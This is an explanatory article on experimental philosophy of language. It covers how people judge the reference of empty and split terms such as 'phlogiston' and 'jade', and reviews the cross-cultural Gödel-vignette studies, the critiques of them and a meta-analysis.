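# What people say a word refers to when nothing fits it or when two things do: the experimental and cross-cultural evidence

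## What are empty and split words, and how are people's judgments about them tested?

The referent of a word is the thing or kind of thing that the word picks out. The referent of "Mount Everest" is a mountain, and the referent of "tiger" is a kind of animal. Philosophers of language disagree about what ties a word to its referent. Everyday cases do little to settle the question, because the rival theories give the same answer when people's beliefs about a thing are true. The theories give different answers when nothing fits a word or when two things do. Philosophers used to decide such cases by their own judgment, but over the past two decades experimenters have begun asking people outside philosophy about them.

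An empty word is one whose associated description fits nothing. A split word is one with two or more good candidates for its referent. In well-known examples from chemistry, "phlogiston" is empty and "jade" is split.

### Jade and phlogiston

The Spanish in sixteenth-century Mesoamerica found people wearing a stone as a cure for colic and named it *piedra de ijada*, "stone of the loin". A French misprint turned the phrase into *le jade*. The American supply had dried up by the middle of the next century. Europeans forgot the stone but kept the name, as the American Museum of Natural History explains in *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, and gave it to the material of the carvings then arriving from China. The French chemist Damour analysed this Chinese material, nephrite, in 1846. He analysed jade again in 1863, after British and French troops had looted the Summer Palace in Beijing and many of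 its carvings had reached Europe. According to Hughes, in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, he found that the intensely green pieces differed chemically from nephrite and named the green stone jadeite, so the word "jade" had covered two materials.

Accounts differ on how Chinese speakers treated the difference between nephrite and jadeite. Hilary Putnam, who helped make the example famous, held that they had always applied their word to both minerals. Joseph LaPorte replied that the word at first covered only nephrite. He says that craftsmen who had worked nephrite for thousands of years saw at once that jadeite was different, hesitated, and then chose to extend the word to it. Levy, in a review of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, found this account underdeveloped, because if the Chinese still distinguish the two stones, their calling both "jade" may mean no more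 than English speakers' calling koalas "bears".

Gemmologists complicate both stories. In *Broken Bangle*, Liu, Hughes and colleagues (2025) say that Chinese has no exact equivalent of "jade". The word *yù* covers nephrite but also agate, turquoise, lapis lazuli and many other carving stones. Jadeite counts as *yù* too, but has its own name, *fei cui*. Barnes (2018) likewise takes *yù* to mean something closer to "valuable stone" than to any one mineral, and dates the import of jadeite from Burma to the years after 1784. If *yù* already had this breadth then, jadeite was just another fine stone to the craftsmen and raised no puzzle about reference. But modern usage is weak evidence for the eighteenth century, and Liu and colleagues are campaigning for the gem trade to replace "jadeite" with "fei cui". The European word is therefore the safer example of a split. Even there, the discovery changed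 little outside mineralogy. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notice of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, experts concluded that jade was two natural kinds, but nobody encouraged the public to talk differently.

"Phlogiston" failed in another way. Many eighteenth-century chemists, following Georg Ernst Stahl, believed that everything combustible contains a substance, phlogiston, which escapes when the thing burns. They used this to explain why a log shrinks to a little ash, and why a candle goes out in a closed jar, because the air could take up no more phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier then argued that burning things combine with a gas from the air, which he named oxygen. Chemists came to accept his account, and no substance turned out to do what Stahl's followers believed phlogiston did.

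### Two theories of reference

Did phlogiston exist? Almost everyone today would say no. Whether the answer follows from the chemistry alone depends on how words get their referents.

Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009), in *Against Arguments from Reference*, reduce descriptivism to two claims. The first is that competent speakers associate a word with a description that specifies a set of properties. The second is that the word refers to whatever uniquely or best satisfies that description, and has no referent if nothing comes close. The description for "phlogiston" is roughly "the substance that all combustible bodies contain and give off in burning". Nothing has those properties, so on this theory "phlogiston" never referred to anything, and phlogiston does not exist.

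The causal-historical theory, which Saul Kripke and Putnam developed in the 1970s, gives the description a much smaller role. Someone introduces a word to refer to a particular thing, and others learn the word and pass it on. The word keeps referring to the original thing as long as this chain holds, even if everything speakers believe about that thing is false. Suppose chemists introduced "phlogiston" for whatever was at work in the fires they were watching, which was in fact oxygen combining with fuel. On this theory, phlogiston exists, and the chemists were wrong about nearly everything concerning it, including the direction it moves.

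People who learn that a belief about X is false may "eliminate" X, saying that it does not exist, or "preserve" it, saying that it exists but differs from what people thought. In experiments, a descriptivist answer treats the word as referring to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. A causal-historical answer treats the word as referring to whatever it was first attached to, however wrong people's beliefs about that thing are.

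The case for preserving phlogiston depends on how the word was introduced. Schloeder's *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* explains how the causal-historical theory treats natural kind words, which are words such as "water" or "tiger" for categories thought to exist in nature. Kripke pictured a "baptism" in which a speaker picks out a sample, of gold for instance, and names the kind it belongs to. The word then refers to everything with the same inner constitution as the sample, which for gold is the atomic number 79. Since any sample belongs to many kinds (a cat is also a mammal and an animal), some causal theorists let the first speakers add a little description, such as "that kind of soft metal". In both versions, if the sample has no inner constitution of the relevant sort, the baptism fails and the word refers to nothing, however long people go on using it.

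Chemists could not point to a sample of phlogiston and identified it by its supposed effects, so what the word refers to depends on which effects fixed its reference. If it was fixed as "whatever makes fuel burn", it refers to oxygen, but if it was fixed as "whatever leaves the fuel as it burns", it refers to no single substance. Joseph Priestley, who prepared oxygen, described it as "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with its phlogiston removed, which also counts against identifying phlogiston with oxygen. A causal theorist can therefore agree that phlogiston does not exist, but the causal theory also allows that it does, which descriptivism rules out.

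"Jade" is hard for both theories to explain. A description such as "tough, lustrous stone, good for carving" fits nephrite and jadeite about equally well, along with many other stones. Taken strictly, the causal-historical theory implies that nephrite, the traditional Chinese carving stone, is not jade, because the Spanish first gave the name to jadeite. Few people would accept that. A causal theorist can answer that Europeans attached the word afresh when they applied it to Chinese carvings, much as "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and now names an island. But the theorist then has to explain when a new attachment has taken place and which stones it covered.

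There may also be no right answer about what a word refers to. Schloeder defends the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's idea of "open texture", that however carefully people define a word, cases may arise that its meaning does not settle. His example is "mother". Until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child, the practices that gave the word its meaning did not need to distinguish the two. On Waismann's view, it is then pointless to ask which woman the word had meant all along. People may have good reasons for choosing one, but those reasons do not come from the word's earlier meaning.

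### From a word to the world

Philosophers care about empty and split words partly because many arguments depend on whether a word refers. Mallon and colleagues call these "arguments from reference" and divide them into three steps. Such an argument assumes a theory of reference for a word, claims that the word does or does not refer given that theory, and concludes that the thing does or does not exist.

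Sceptics about race such as Kwame Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack argue that nothing satisfies ordinary people's beliefs about race, and conclude that there are no races. That follows only if "race" refers by description. Robin Andreasen argues that races are real. She defines them as branches on a family tree of human breeding populations, groups that have reproduced in reasonable isolation from one another, and cites genetic research as evidence that such branches exist. She admits that most people don't have this in mind, but argues, drawing on the causal theory of reference, that people's mistakes about a kind don't show that it is unreal. The two sides could therefore agree about human genetics and still disagree about whether races exist.

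Arguments from reference take a theory of reference as a premise, and philosophers have mostly chosen that theory by testing candidates against judgments about particular cases, real and imaginary. Mallon and colleagues object that these judgments vary. In a 2004 experiment, the same four philosophers had found that American students gave causal-historical answers about a personal name more often than Chinese students in Hong Kong, with sizeable minorities dissenting in both groups. One could reply that a word refers differently for people with different judgments. Mallon and colleagues discuss this reply using the word "belief", but the same reasoning applies to "race". A person with descriptivist judgments who says "races do not exist" and one with causal-historical judgments who says "races exist" could then both be right, just as someone in New York can truly say that it is noon while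 someone in Paris truly says that it is not. Because judgments also vary within cultures, and nobody knows all of their own judgments about the relevant cases, two people arguing about race could not tell whether they disagreed. Mallon and colleagues think this is absurd and conclude that philosophers should give up arguments from reference.

Pinder (2017), in *The Explication Defence of Arguments from Reference*, accepts for the sake of argument that the variation is real, though he notes that the experiments concerned proper names, which "race" is not. He also thinks that proving the judgments uniform would not rescue such arguments, because their proponents would still have to justify the theory of reference they assume. He instead defends the arguments using Rudolf Carnap's notion of explication, in which a theorist replaces a loose everyday concept with a stipulated one that should be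 similar enough to the original, precise, fruitful and, if possible, simple. The theorist may also stipulate how the word for the new concept refers. Pinder reads Andreasen as doing this with "race", so that the word applies to whatever meets her definition and she needs no causal theory or survey of ordinary speakers.

This protects the biologist's use of the word, but a sceptic who denies that races exist as most people conceive of them can accept every branch on Andreasen's tree without changing their view. How much the sceptic and the biologist disagree depends on how close the new concept is to the ordinary one, and so on what ordinary speakers mean by "race". Researchers can study that by asking them.

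### Three ways of asking

In most of the experiments, participants answer a question about a short story, called a vignette. These experiments use three kinds of task.

A reference question asks whom or what a speaker in a vignette is talking about. The best-known example adapts Kripke's story about the logician Kurt Gödel. John has learned only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In the story, a man called Schmidt did the work and died, and his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and claimed the credit. When John uses the name "Gödel", is he talking about the person who really made the discovery, or the person who took the manuscript? The descriptivist answer is the discoverer, since he fits the only description John has, and the causal-historical answer is the man who took the manuscript. Kripke's story of Jonah is used in the same way to test empty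 words. The man at the origin of the name did none of the things people believe of Jonah, and neither did anyone else, so the descriptivist answer is that the name refers to nobody.

In a truth-value judgment, participants say whether a sentence containing the word is true or false. Hansen (2015), in *Experimental Philosophy of Language*, gives an item from a later study by Machery and others, in which the astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih takes Gödel's place in the story. A character named Ivy says, "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer." Her claim is false if the name refers to the man who took the credit, and true if it refers to the real discoverer. The experimenter infers what the name refers to from participants' verdicts, so they never have to say it themselves. The same method works for words that are not names, with a sentence such as "Phlogiston exists." Hansen points out that even here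 participants are judging someone's claim rather than using the word themselves.

In elicited production, participants write their own sentences with the word, so the experimenter observes how they use it rather than their opinions about its use. In an invented example for an empty word, participants read about Stahl's theory and Lavoisier's findings, then write two or three sentences for a children's encyclopaedia entry on "Phlogiston". Someone who writes "There is no such thing" has eliminated phlogiston, and someone who writes "Phlogiston is really a gas in the air" has preserved it. Responses can be hard to sort, because a natural sentence such as "Phlogiston was an old idea about fire" fits either category.

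### Determinate and stable answers

An answer is determinate if most people converge on it and individuals do not contradict themselves. A single question can measure convergence but cannot detect contradiction. Suppose half of a group says phlogiston exists and half says it does not. The group may contain two camps, each using the word consistently, or it may contain people who would agree with both "Phlogiston does not exist" and, a minute later, "Phlogiston turned out to be oxygen". Researchers can distinguish these cases only by asking the same person about both sentences. Two consistent camps suggest that people mean different things by the word, while widespread self-contradiction suggests that many of them have no settled meaning for such cases.

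An answer is stable if it stays the same across wording, order, time, reflection and population. Stability is independent of convergence. Nine people in ten might agree that races do not exist when the question follows a passage on genetics, and most of them might say that races do exist when it follows a passage on ancestry. Each result would look determinate on its own. An even split that reappeared in every country, under every wording and a month later would be stable, but it would give a philosopher no single answer as a premise for an argument from reference.

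## Do people in different cultures agree on whom a name refers to?

Most experiments on names use the story of Gödel and Schmidt, which Saul Kripke devised as a counterexample to descriptivism. In the story, Schmidt made a discovery for which Gödel took the credit, so descriptivism implies that people who know Gödel only as the discoverer are referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought this was obviously false: "We simply are not." Nearly all philosophers agreed with him, including most of his opponents, who revised descriptivism to match his judgment.

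The philosophers Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich predicted that Westerners would side with Kripke more often than East Asians would. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his collaborators had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. Kripke's theory relies on a chain of causes to explain whom a name refers to, while descriptivism relies on a match with a description.

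### The 2004 experiment

Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, tested the prediction on undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey and at the University of Hong Kong. They screened the students with a questionnaire about their background, which left 31 Western and 41 Chinese participants. The University of Hong Kong is an English-speaking university, and both groups read the same English text. Each student read four vignettes, two based on the Gödel story and two on Kripke's story of Jonah, in which the description fits nobody.

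One Gödel vignette kept Kripke's characters. John knows Gödel only as the man who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, and in the story most people who have heard the name are like him. Participants said whom John has in mind when he uses the name, and could choose (A) the true author of the proof or (B) the man who took the manuscript and the credit. Neither option named the man it described. The other vignette had a Chinese setting. Ivy, a schoolgirl in Hong Kong, has heard only that Tsu Ch'ung Chih first determined the precise times of the solstices. In the story, he stole that discovery from an astronomer who died soon after making it.

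Each causal-historical answer (B) scored one point, so a student could score between 0 and 2 on the Gödel vignettes. The Americans averaged 1.13 (about 56% of answers) and the Hong Kong students 0.63 (about 31%). The difference was statistically significant for the total and for each vignette. Li (2021), in *The Origin of Cross-Cultural Differences in Referential Intuitions*, reports that 58% of the Americans and 29% of the Hong Kong students gave the causal-historical answer on the vignette with Kripke's own characters. An earlier pilot, which used two different Gödel-type stories with 19 students in Charleston and 32 in Hong Kong, produced a larger gap, 1.42 against 0.65. There was no gap between the groups on the Jonah vignettes.

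Students within each group disagreed a lot. The standard deviations were 0.88 for the Americans and 0.84 for the Hong Kong students, on a scale from 0 to 2. Machery and colleagues suggested that each culture might contain smaller groups with different judgments, or that one person might judge differently on different occasions. The published figures allow a rough check for the Americans, because only one set of scores for 31 people gives that mean and standard deviation. Fourteen students chose the thief both times, ten chose the discoverer both times, and seven chose each once. If they had all answered at random, about fifteen would have chosen each once. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who gave the same answer both times, though nearly a quarter of the group gave different answers to two stories with the same structure.

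The result matched the prediction from cultural psychology but did little to confirm the reasoning behind it. The experimenters had not measured anyone's attention to causes, and they acknowledged that the two groups might have understood the question differently. Most of the later dispute is about whether the groups did.

### Second languages and Shakespeare

Barry Lam argued in 2010 that the Hong Kong students might have answered as they did because they were reading a second language. He gave Cantonese speakers a story in Cantonese about a group of people who believe only one thing about Shakespeare, that he wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. In the story, a German named Spencer wrote the play and died before it came out, and Shakespeare found it and published it as his own. Lam asked whether these people are talking about Shakespeare or Spencer when they use the name "Shakespeare". Most of the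 Cantonese speakers gave the causal-historical answer, Shakespeare, as English speakers did.

Machery, Deutsch and colleagues (2010) responded with two experiments in *Semantic intuitions*. They first gave 71 Hong Kong undergraduates the original Gödel vignette in Chinese, and 61% chose the discoverer, compared with 71% for the English version six years earlier. Among 82 Americans who took the English version online, 62% chose the thief. They then gave Lam's Shakespeare story to Hong Kong participants in English, and 18 of 19 answered "Shakespeare". All ten people who read a new translation of Lam's Cantonese text gave the same answer. The answers therefore depended on the story, and little on whether people read it in English or Chinese.

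Machery and colleagues pointed to two features of Lam's text that could explain why its story of a stolen work produced such different answers from the Gödel vignette. First, most people in the Gödel vignette share John's ignorance, but in Lam's only one group knows so little about Shakespeare. A descriptivist could assume that everyone else also knows him as the author of *Hamlet*, *Macbeth* and the sonnets, and he still fits that fuller description. Second, Lam's question offers "Shakespeare" and "Spencer" as the two options, and anyone who uses "Shakespeare" to label the man who published the play has already accepted that the name belongs to him. The original question avoids this by describing the two men instead of naming them. Both explanations are plausible, but Machery and colleagues did not test either in their reply.

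Lam also suggested that the Hong Kong students may have taken "Gödel" to be openly shorthand for a description, as "Jack the Ripper" is for whoever committed a series of murders in Whitechapel in 1888. Machery and colleagues replied that treating "Gödel" this way is the same as making a descriptivist judgment about it, so the proposal redescribes the cultural difference without explaining it away. They also noted that a sizeable minority of Lam's own American sample gave descriptivist answers, so his data also showed disagreement within one culture.

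### Whose point of view?

Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood raised a different problem in 2011, which is that the narrator of the story knows Gödel is a thief but John doesn't. A participant who sees things as John does will say that he is talking about "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic", because John believes that is who Gödel is. This answer looks descriptivist, but the participant may agree with Kripke about names. When Sytsma and Livengood reworded the question to stress the narrator's knowledge, the share of causal-historical answers among Americans rose from 39% to 57%, and a still more explicit wording raised it to about 74%. A wording that stressed John's beliefs lowered it to 22%.

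Sytsma and colleagues (2015), in *Reference in the Land of the Rising Sun*, then tested the four wordings with Japanese participants. They gave the English versions to 596 Americans and Japanese translations to 221 students at five Japanese universities. To check the translation, they had the Japanese text translated back into English and gave the result to another 583 Americans. Each participant answered only one version.

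| Question about John's use of "Gödel" | Americans | Japanese | Americans, text translated back from Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: is he talking about... | 54.7% | 29.9% | 60.0% |
| John's view: does John think he is talking about... | 31.3% | 30.8% | 20.0% |
| Narrator's view: is he actually talking about... | 57.4% | 39.2% | 67.3% |
| Narrator's view, clarified | 68.5% | 41.2% | 56.8% |

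*Share of participants giving the causal-historical answer.*

Changing the wording shifted the Americans' answers by up to 37 percentage points. It shifted the Japanese participants' answers by about 11 points, too little to be statistically significant in groups of 51 to 67 people. Americans who read the back-translated text followed the American pattern, except on the clarified question. An awkward phrase caused the exception, and the figure rose to 69.9% among 143 new participants who read a corrected version. Sytsma and colleagues tentatively concluded that the cultural difference was genuine and that neither the language nor the point of view explained it.

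The row for John's view suggests another interpretation. That question asks what John believes, and he believes he is talking about the discoverer whichever theory of names is correct. Americans and Japanese answered it almost identically, and the Japanese gave much the same answers to the other three questions. The Japanese participants may be descriptivists, or they may share Kripke's judgment but have kept answering from John's point of view despite the rewording.

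Beebe and Undercoffer looked for further sources of error in the materials, among them the word "learned". Saying that John has learned that Gödel proved the theorem normally implies that Gödel did prove it, which the story then denies. In *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions* (2016), they reported that the cross-cultural difference remained after they controlled for point of view, misleading cues in the text and how people interpret the speech acts in the story.

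### How to say "the person" in Japanese

English distinguishes "a person" from "the person", but Chinese and Japanese have no articles, so the translated questions offered choices that read, word for word, "person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" and "person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed credit for the work". Izumi, Kasaki and colleagues, in *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation in Judgments about Reference*, argue that this changes the question. Someone can truly say that John is talking about a perpetual motion machine, although no such machine exists, because the sentence reports what John has in mind. The Japanese phrases allow the same kind of reading. John certainly has in mind someone who discovered the theorem, and he has no thought of anyone stealing a manuscript, so on this reading the discoverer is the right answer under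 both theories of names.

They tested the idea on Japanese university students. One group read the earlier Japanese question, and 30.6% gave the causal-historical answer, almost exactly the share that Sytsma and colleagues had found. The other group read a version that added the demonstrative *sono*, which is close to "the" or "that", and the phrase "appeared in the text". This version also described the options as the discoverer "unknown to John" and the man "widely believed" to have made the discovery. In this group, 50% gave the causal-historical answer.

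A second experiment, with 1,062 students, tested the changes separately and together. Without any of them, 37% gave the causal-historical answer. Adding *sono* alone gave 36%, and adding *sono* with "appeared in the text" gave 44%, which was not a statistically significant rise. The clarifying phrases alone raised the share to 62%, and all the changes together gave 55%. These results count against the argument about articles. If the missing "the" had been the problem, *sono* should have helped, since it rules out the reading "some person or other". Instead, it helped to remind readers of what John did not know, as Sytsma and Livengood had done with Americans.

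Sytsma and colleagues had also tried such a reminder in Japanese, and only 41% of their participants gave the causal-historical answer. Izumi and colleagues attribute this to the translation, which put the reminder in a separate bracketed sentence, "John doesn't know this", that could easily mean that John doesn't know whom he is talking about. Their own version included the reminder in the description of the discoverer. They did not test English speakers, though, and comparing their 50% or 55% with the 56.5% of Americans in 2004 overstates the similarity, because those Americans read a question with no reminders. Americans who did get reminders gave the causal-historical answer about 69% of the time. The best Japanese result, 62%, is about seven points lower, a much smaller gap than the 25 points in the original experiment.

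### Seven-year-olds

If the difference came from university education or from practice with surveys, young children shouldn't show it. *What is in a name* (2018), by Jincai Li and colleagues, compared 40 English-speaking children in the United States with 30 Mandarin-speaking children in China, aged between six and a half and eight and a third, along with 47 adults in each country. The study used truth-value judgments, which work with children as young as three, instead of the standard question, which requires participants to reason about a hypothetical situation and comment on someone else's use of a word. American children and adults were both more likely than their Chinese counterparts to answer in line with the causal-historical theory, so the difference was present by about age seven.

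So whatever causes the difference takes effect early. However, the children differed in both language and upbringing, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

Li later proposed that most of the variation comes from habits of perspective-taking and not from different judgments about names. On this account, people in the two cultures tend to adopt different points of view when they read the Gödel story. Li thinks the Japanese study missed the effect because its rewording did not work well enough. Sytsma and Livengood had already needed a second, more explicit version for Americans, and even then some participants may still have taken John's point of view. The experiments of Izumi and colleagues give this some support, because a clearer reminder of John's ignorance shifted Japanese students' answers by 25 points. That would be odd if their original answers had expressed a settled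 view that names refer by description.

Islam and Baggio "replicated the results of Machery et al. (2004)", according to a quotation in FORRT's *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. But they also found that people who did not give causal-historical answers did not consistently give descriptivist answers. If that is right, "descriptivist" describes an answer on a particular vignette better than it describes a kind of person. The same entry records a 2018 replication as a failure. That replication was part of a project to repeat well-known studies in experimental philosophy, and it used Dutch participants for its Western sample.

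### Pooling the studies

Researchers have combined these experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. They started with 482 publications that cite the 2004 paper and ended with 13 studies, which together had 61 vignettes, 4,691 participants and 8,959 answers. The Western samples came mostly from the United States, with others from France, the Netherlands, England, Germany and Italy. The East Asian samples came from Hong Kong, mainland China, Japan and Mongolia. They ran the analysis once for all vignettes and once for only the Gödel vignettes that kept the original design.

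| | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westerners, original Gödel design | 55% | 50–59% | 35–77% |
| East Asians, original Gödel design | 36% | 32–41% | 26–48% |
| Relative risk, original Gödel design | 1.36 | 1.20–1.54 | 1.03–1.80 |
| Westerners, all vignettes | 58% | 52–62% | 35–77% |
| East Asians, all vignettes | 50% | 41–59% | 19–80% |
| Relative risk, all vignettes | 1.18 | 1.09–1.27 | 0.96–1.44 |

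*Percentages are shares of causal-historical answers.*

On the Gödel vignettes, Westerners were 1.36 times as likely as East Asians to give the causal-historical answer. This relative risk is lower than the ratio of the two groups' averages (55% to 36%, or about 1.5) because it uses only the vignettes given to both groups, while the averages also include vignettes that only one group saw.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average effect. The average relative risk on the Gödel vignettes probably lies between 1.20 and 1.54, so on average there is a cultural difference. A prediction interval shows where the result of the next similar study is likely to fall. Adding studies narrows the confidence interval, but the prediction interval stays wide if the true effect varies from study to study. Here the next study could easily find a relative risk of 1.03, a difference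 too small to notice, or of 1.80. The failed replication of 2018 is therefore unsurprising even if the average effect is real.

The prediction interval for Westerners matters more for philosophy than the one for the difference between Westerners and East Asians. It runs from 35% to 77% causal-historical answers, so a future Western sample could have a majority for the discoverer. American results on the original question already fall on both sides of half. The share of causal-historical answers was 39% in Sytsma and Livengood's 2011 study, 55% in the 2015 study, 58% in 2004 and 62% in the reply to Lam. East Asian answers to this vignette are more predictable, and their interval, 26% to 48%, is entirely below half.

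If chance alone explained the differences between samples, the large studies would have agreed, but their results varied too. The researchers therefore looked for features of the experiments that might explain the variation, such as the language, the participants' nationality, the story, and the phrasing of the question and answers. Together, these features accounted for about 47% of the variance in Western answers and 64% in East Asian answers. But no single feature mattered in all the analyses, and with around twenty features and fewer than fifty results for each group, some of the variance they seemed to explain may be due to chance. Nobody has identified the source of the remaining variance. It might be a detail of procedure that the papers left out, or a difference between groups of students that doesn't follow the division between East and West. Until someone identifies it, a gap between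 one American sample and one Chinese sample is weak evidence about culture, because two American samples can differ by almost as much.

The researchers found no sign that unwelcome results had gone unpublished. The more explicit narrator's wording made causal-historical answers more common in both populations and narrowed the gap between them, though only six vignettes used it. When the researchers left out the Gödel vignettes, the cultural difference disappeared.

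A larger, more recent study points the same way. In five online replications, over 2,000 Mandarin speakers read the Gödel and Jonah stories and Putnam's Twin Earth story, about a planet whose "water" looks like ours but has a different chemical make-up. The study compared their answers with published answers from English speakers, and only the Gödel story produced robust cultural differences. Both groups also answered questions about invented words for tools and games much as they answered questions about names and natural kinds, which raises doubts about what such stories measure.

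The general claim that Westerners and East Asians have different theories of names goes beyond the evidence. They differ, on average, in how they answer one type of question about a man who takes credit for another man's work.

### Putting it to a vote

Suppose that 100 Westerners and 100 East Asians read the original Gödel story and answer at the average rates from the meta-analysis. Among the Westerners, 55 say that John is talking about Gödel, the thief, and 45 say Schmidt, the discoverer. Among the East Asians, 36 say Gödel and 64 say Schmidt. If the majority in each group decided the matter, "Gödel" would refer to Gödel for the Westerners and to Schmidt for the East Asians. But more than a third of each group disagrees with its majority, and if six Westerners changed their answers, both majorities would choose Schmidt.

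Pooling the votes gives 91 for the thief and 109 for the discoverer, but this result depends on the two groups being the same size. With three Westerners for every East Asian, the thief would win narrowly, by about 50.3% to 49.7%. The majority answer in a mixed population would therefore depend on the proportion of each group.

Culture matters even less for the chance that two people agree about Gödel. Two Westerners picked at random from the group would give the same answer about 50% of the time, two East Asians about 54%, and a Westerner and an East Asian about 49%.

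Neither group gives a uniform answer, and the Western majority is not stable across samples. Machery and colleagues list three conclusions a philosopher could draw if the cultural difference is real: names refer in the same way everywhere and people's judgments are a poor guide to how; names refer differently in different cultures; or some languages have no proper names. They doubt that philosophers would welcome any of these. The second would also fail to explain the dissenters, because those 45 Westerners and 36 East Asians would have to be wrong about how names work in their own culture.

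## Do these tests measure what a word refers to?

The dissenters in the Gödel experiments may have been answering a different question from the one the experimenters meant to ask, so they were not necessarily wrong about names. Critics have long suspected this of many participants, and experimenters on both sides have tried to test it.

### What John has in mind

The oldest of these objections rests on a distinction Kripke himself drew, between semantic reference and speaker's reference. Two men see someone in the distance, take him for Jones, and remark that Jones is raking the leaves. The man is actually Smith. The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, who is its semantic referent. But in another sense the men are talking about Smith, the person they noticed, who is the speaker's referent. If someone asked whom the men were talking about, either "Jones" or "Smith" would be a reasonable answer.

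Kirk Ludwig in 2007 and Max Deutsch in 2009 argued that the question about John is ambiguous in the same way, so a participant who chooses the discoverer may only be reporting whom John has in mind. There is some direct evidence of such misreadings. Devitt and Porot report in *The Reference of Proper Names* (2018) that Sytsma and Livengood asked 73 participants how they had understood the question, and 44 said it was about whom John *thinks* he is talking about.

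Machery and Stephen Stich replied that the question cannot be about speaker's reference, because that depends on what a speaker intends on a particular occasion, and the story describes no occasion on which John uses the name. In *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition*, Heck tested this reply with another story that describes no such occasion. Grace lives in an apartment complex called Laughing Pines and believes her neighbour Bob's false tales about his career as a professional baseball player. Lily, a neighbour Grace has never met, did play professionally. Heck asked whom Grace is talking about when she uses the phrase "the baseball player who lives at Laughing Pines". The phrase fits only Lily, but 38 of 39 people answered Bob. People may look past the literal meaning of a description more easily than that of a name, but Machery and Stich's argument was not specific to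 names.

Machery, Justin Sytsma and Deutsch then reworded the question to ask whom John is "actually" talking about, "regardless of who he intends to be talking about", and got much the same answers as before. Heck tried this wording on 43 first-year students, using a story like Kripke's. Alex sees a man cleaning the pool next door, takes him for the neighbour, Smith, and asks, "What's Smith doing?" The man is Jones, whom Smith has hired. The name "Smith" plainly refers to Smith, but 23 of the 43 said that Alex was actually talking about the pool cleaner. If the wording doesn't direct people to the name's reference in this easy case, it probably doesn't in the Gödel case either.

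Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch also changed the story so that John, while revising for an exam, remarks that Gödel probably won a huge number of awards. Schmidt died before anyone published the proof, so only the thief can have won awards for it. The experimenters reasoned that John must intend to talk about the thief, and that anyone who still chose the discoverer must be answering about the name. Among the Americans, 74% chose the thief, compared with 56% of the Chinese participants. If the reasoning is right, about a quarter of the Americans and 44% of the Chinese participants disagree with Kripke about the name itself, and the cultural gap is real.

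Heck objects that John doesn't know that the prover and the prize-winner are different people, so he intends to talk about the man who proved the theorem and also about the man who won the awards. Participants who think about John's intentions can pick either man, so choosing the prover doesn't show that they are thinking about what the name refers to. The same is true of causal-historical answers, because a participant who chooses the prize-winner may also be reporting one of John's intentions. Heck accepts this, and thinks it possible that every participant in these experiments was answering about speaker's reference. Heck's two small experiments show that people can read such questions this way, but not how many did so in the Gödel case.

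Devitt and Porot avoided the problem by leaving John out. They asked 20 Americans whom the name itself refers to, and 80% chose the thief. In a repeat with 30 people, 90% did. But only 53% did in their own pilot, which had a shorter question and one different phrase in the story. *Experimentally Testing the Intuitions about Semantic Reference* describes another redesigned test, which found mostly descriptivists under a lenient standard of consistency across trials. So removing the ambiguity has not made the answers agree.

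### Opinions about a name and use of it

The philosopher Genoveva Martí objected in 2009 that even a perfectly clear reference question would collect the wrong evidence. It asks for people's opinions about how a name works, but the evidence for a theory of reference is how people use names, and people can use a name competently while being wrong about how it works. She proposed a different ending for the Gödel story, in which the fraud comes to light and John exclaims that "we have found out that Gödel was a thief and a liar". Participants then say what they think of his reaction. Someone who replies "John's right, Gödel was a thief" has used the name for the thief without expressing any opinion about reference.

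Machery, Christopher Olivola and Molly de Blanc answered her by asking people in India, Mongolia and France whether Ivy, a schoolgirl, is right when she says that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer. They also asked the usual reference question. In each country, about a third of participants called Ivy's claim true, which is the descriptivist answer. Slightly more gave the descriptivist answer to the reference question, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that people's opinions about names match their use of names, and that use also varies within each country.

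Devitt and Porot point out that this conclusion would damage theories of reference more than the 2004 result did. A philosopher can stop consulting people's opinions and study their usage instead. But if usage is split, either each name has two conventions, or members of one community speak different languages, or reference plays no part in explaining what names mean.

Martí replied that judging Ivy's claim is still not using the name. Devitt and Porot disagreed, arguing that calling a claim true is a way of making it oneself. Participants who know from the story that another astronomer made the discovery, and who still answer "true", must have understood the name as referring to that astronomer. Devitt and Porot regard "false" as weaker evidence, because a participant might reject the claim without having taken the name to refer to either man.

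Vignolo and Domaneschi, in *Referential intuitions are still problematic*, tested this with 103 Italian students. In their version of the Gödel story, a student named Mary says, "Gödel was a great logician", and 36 participants (35%) called her claim true. Participants then imagined that Mary had asked them to write Gödel's biography. They chose whether to write about the discoverer or the thief, and whether to call the book "The biography of Gödel" or "The biography of Schmidt". A consistent descriptivist would write about the discoverer and put Gödel's name in the title. Of the 36 who had answered "true", only six did so, while 24 chose to write about the thief and call the book "The biography of Gödel".

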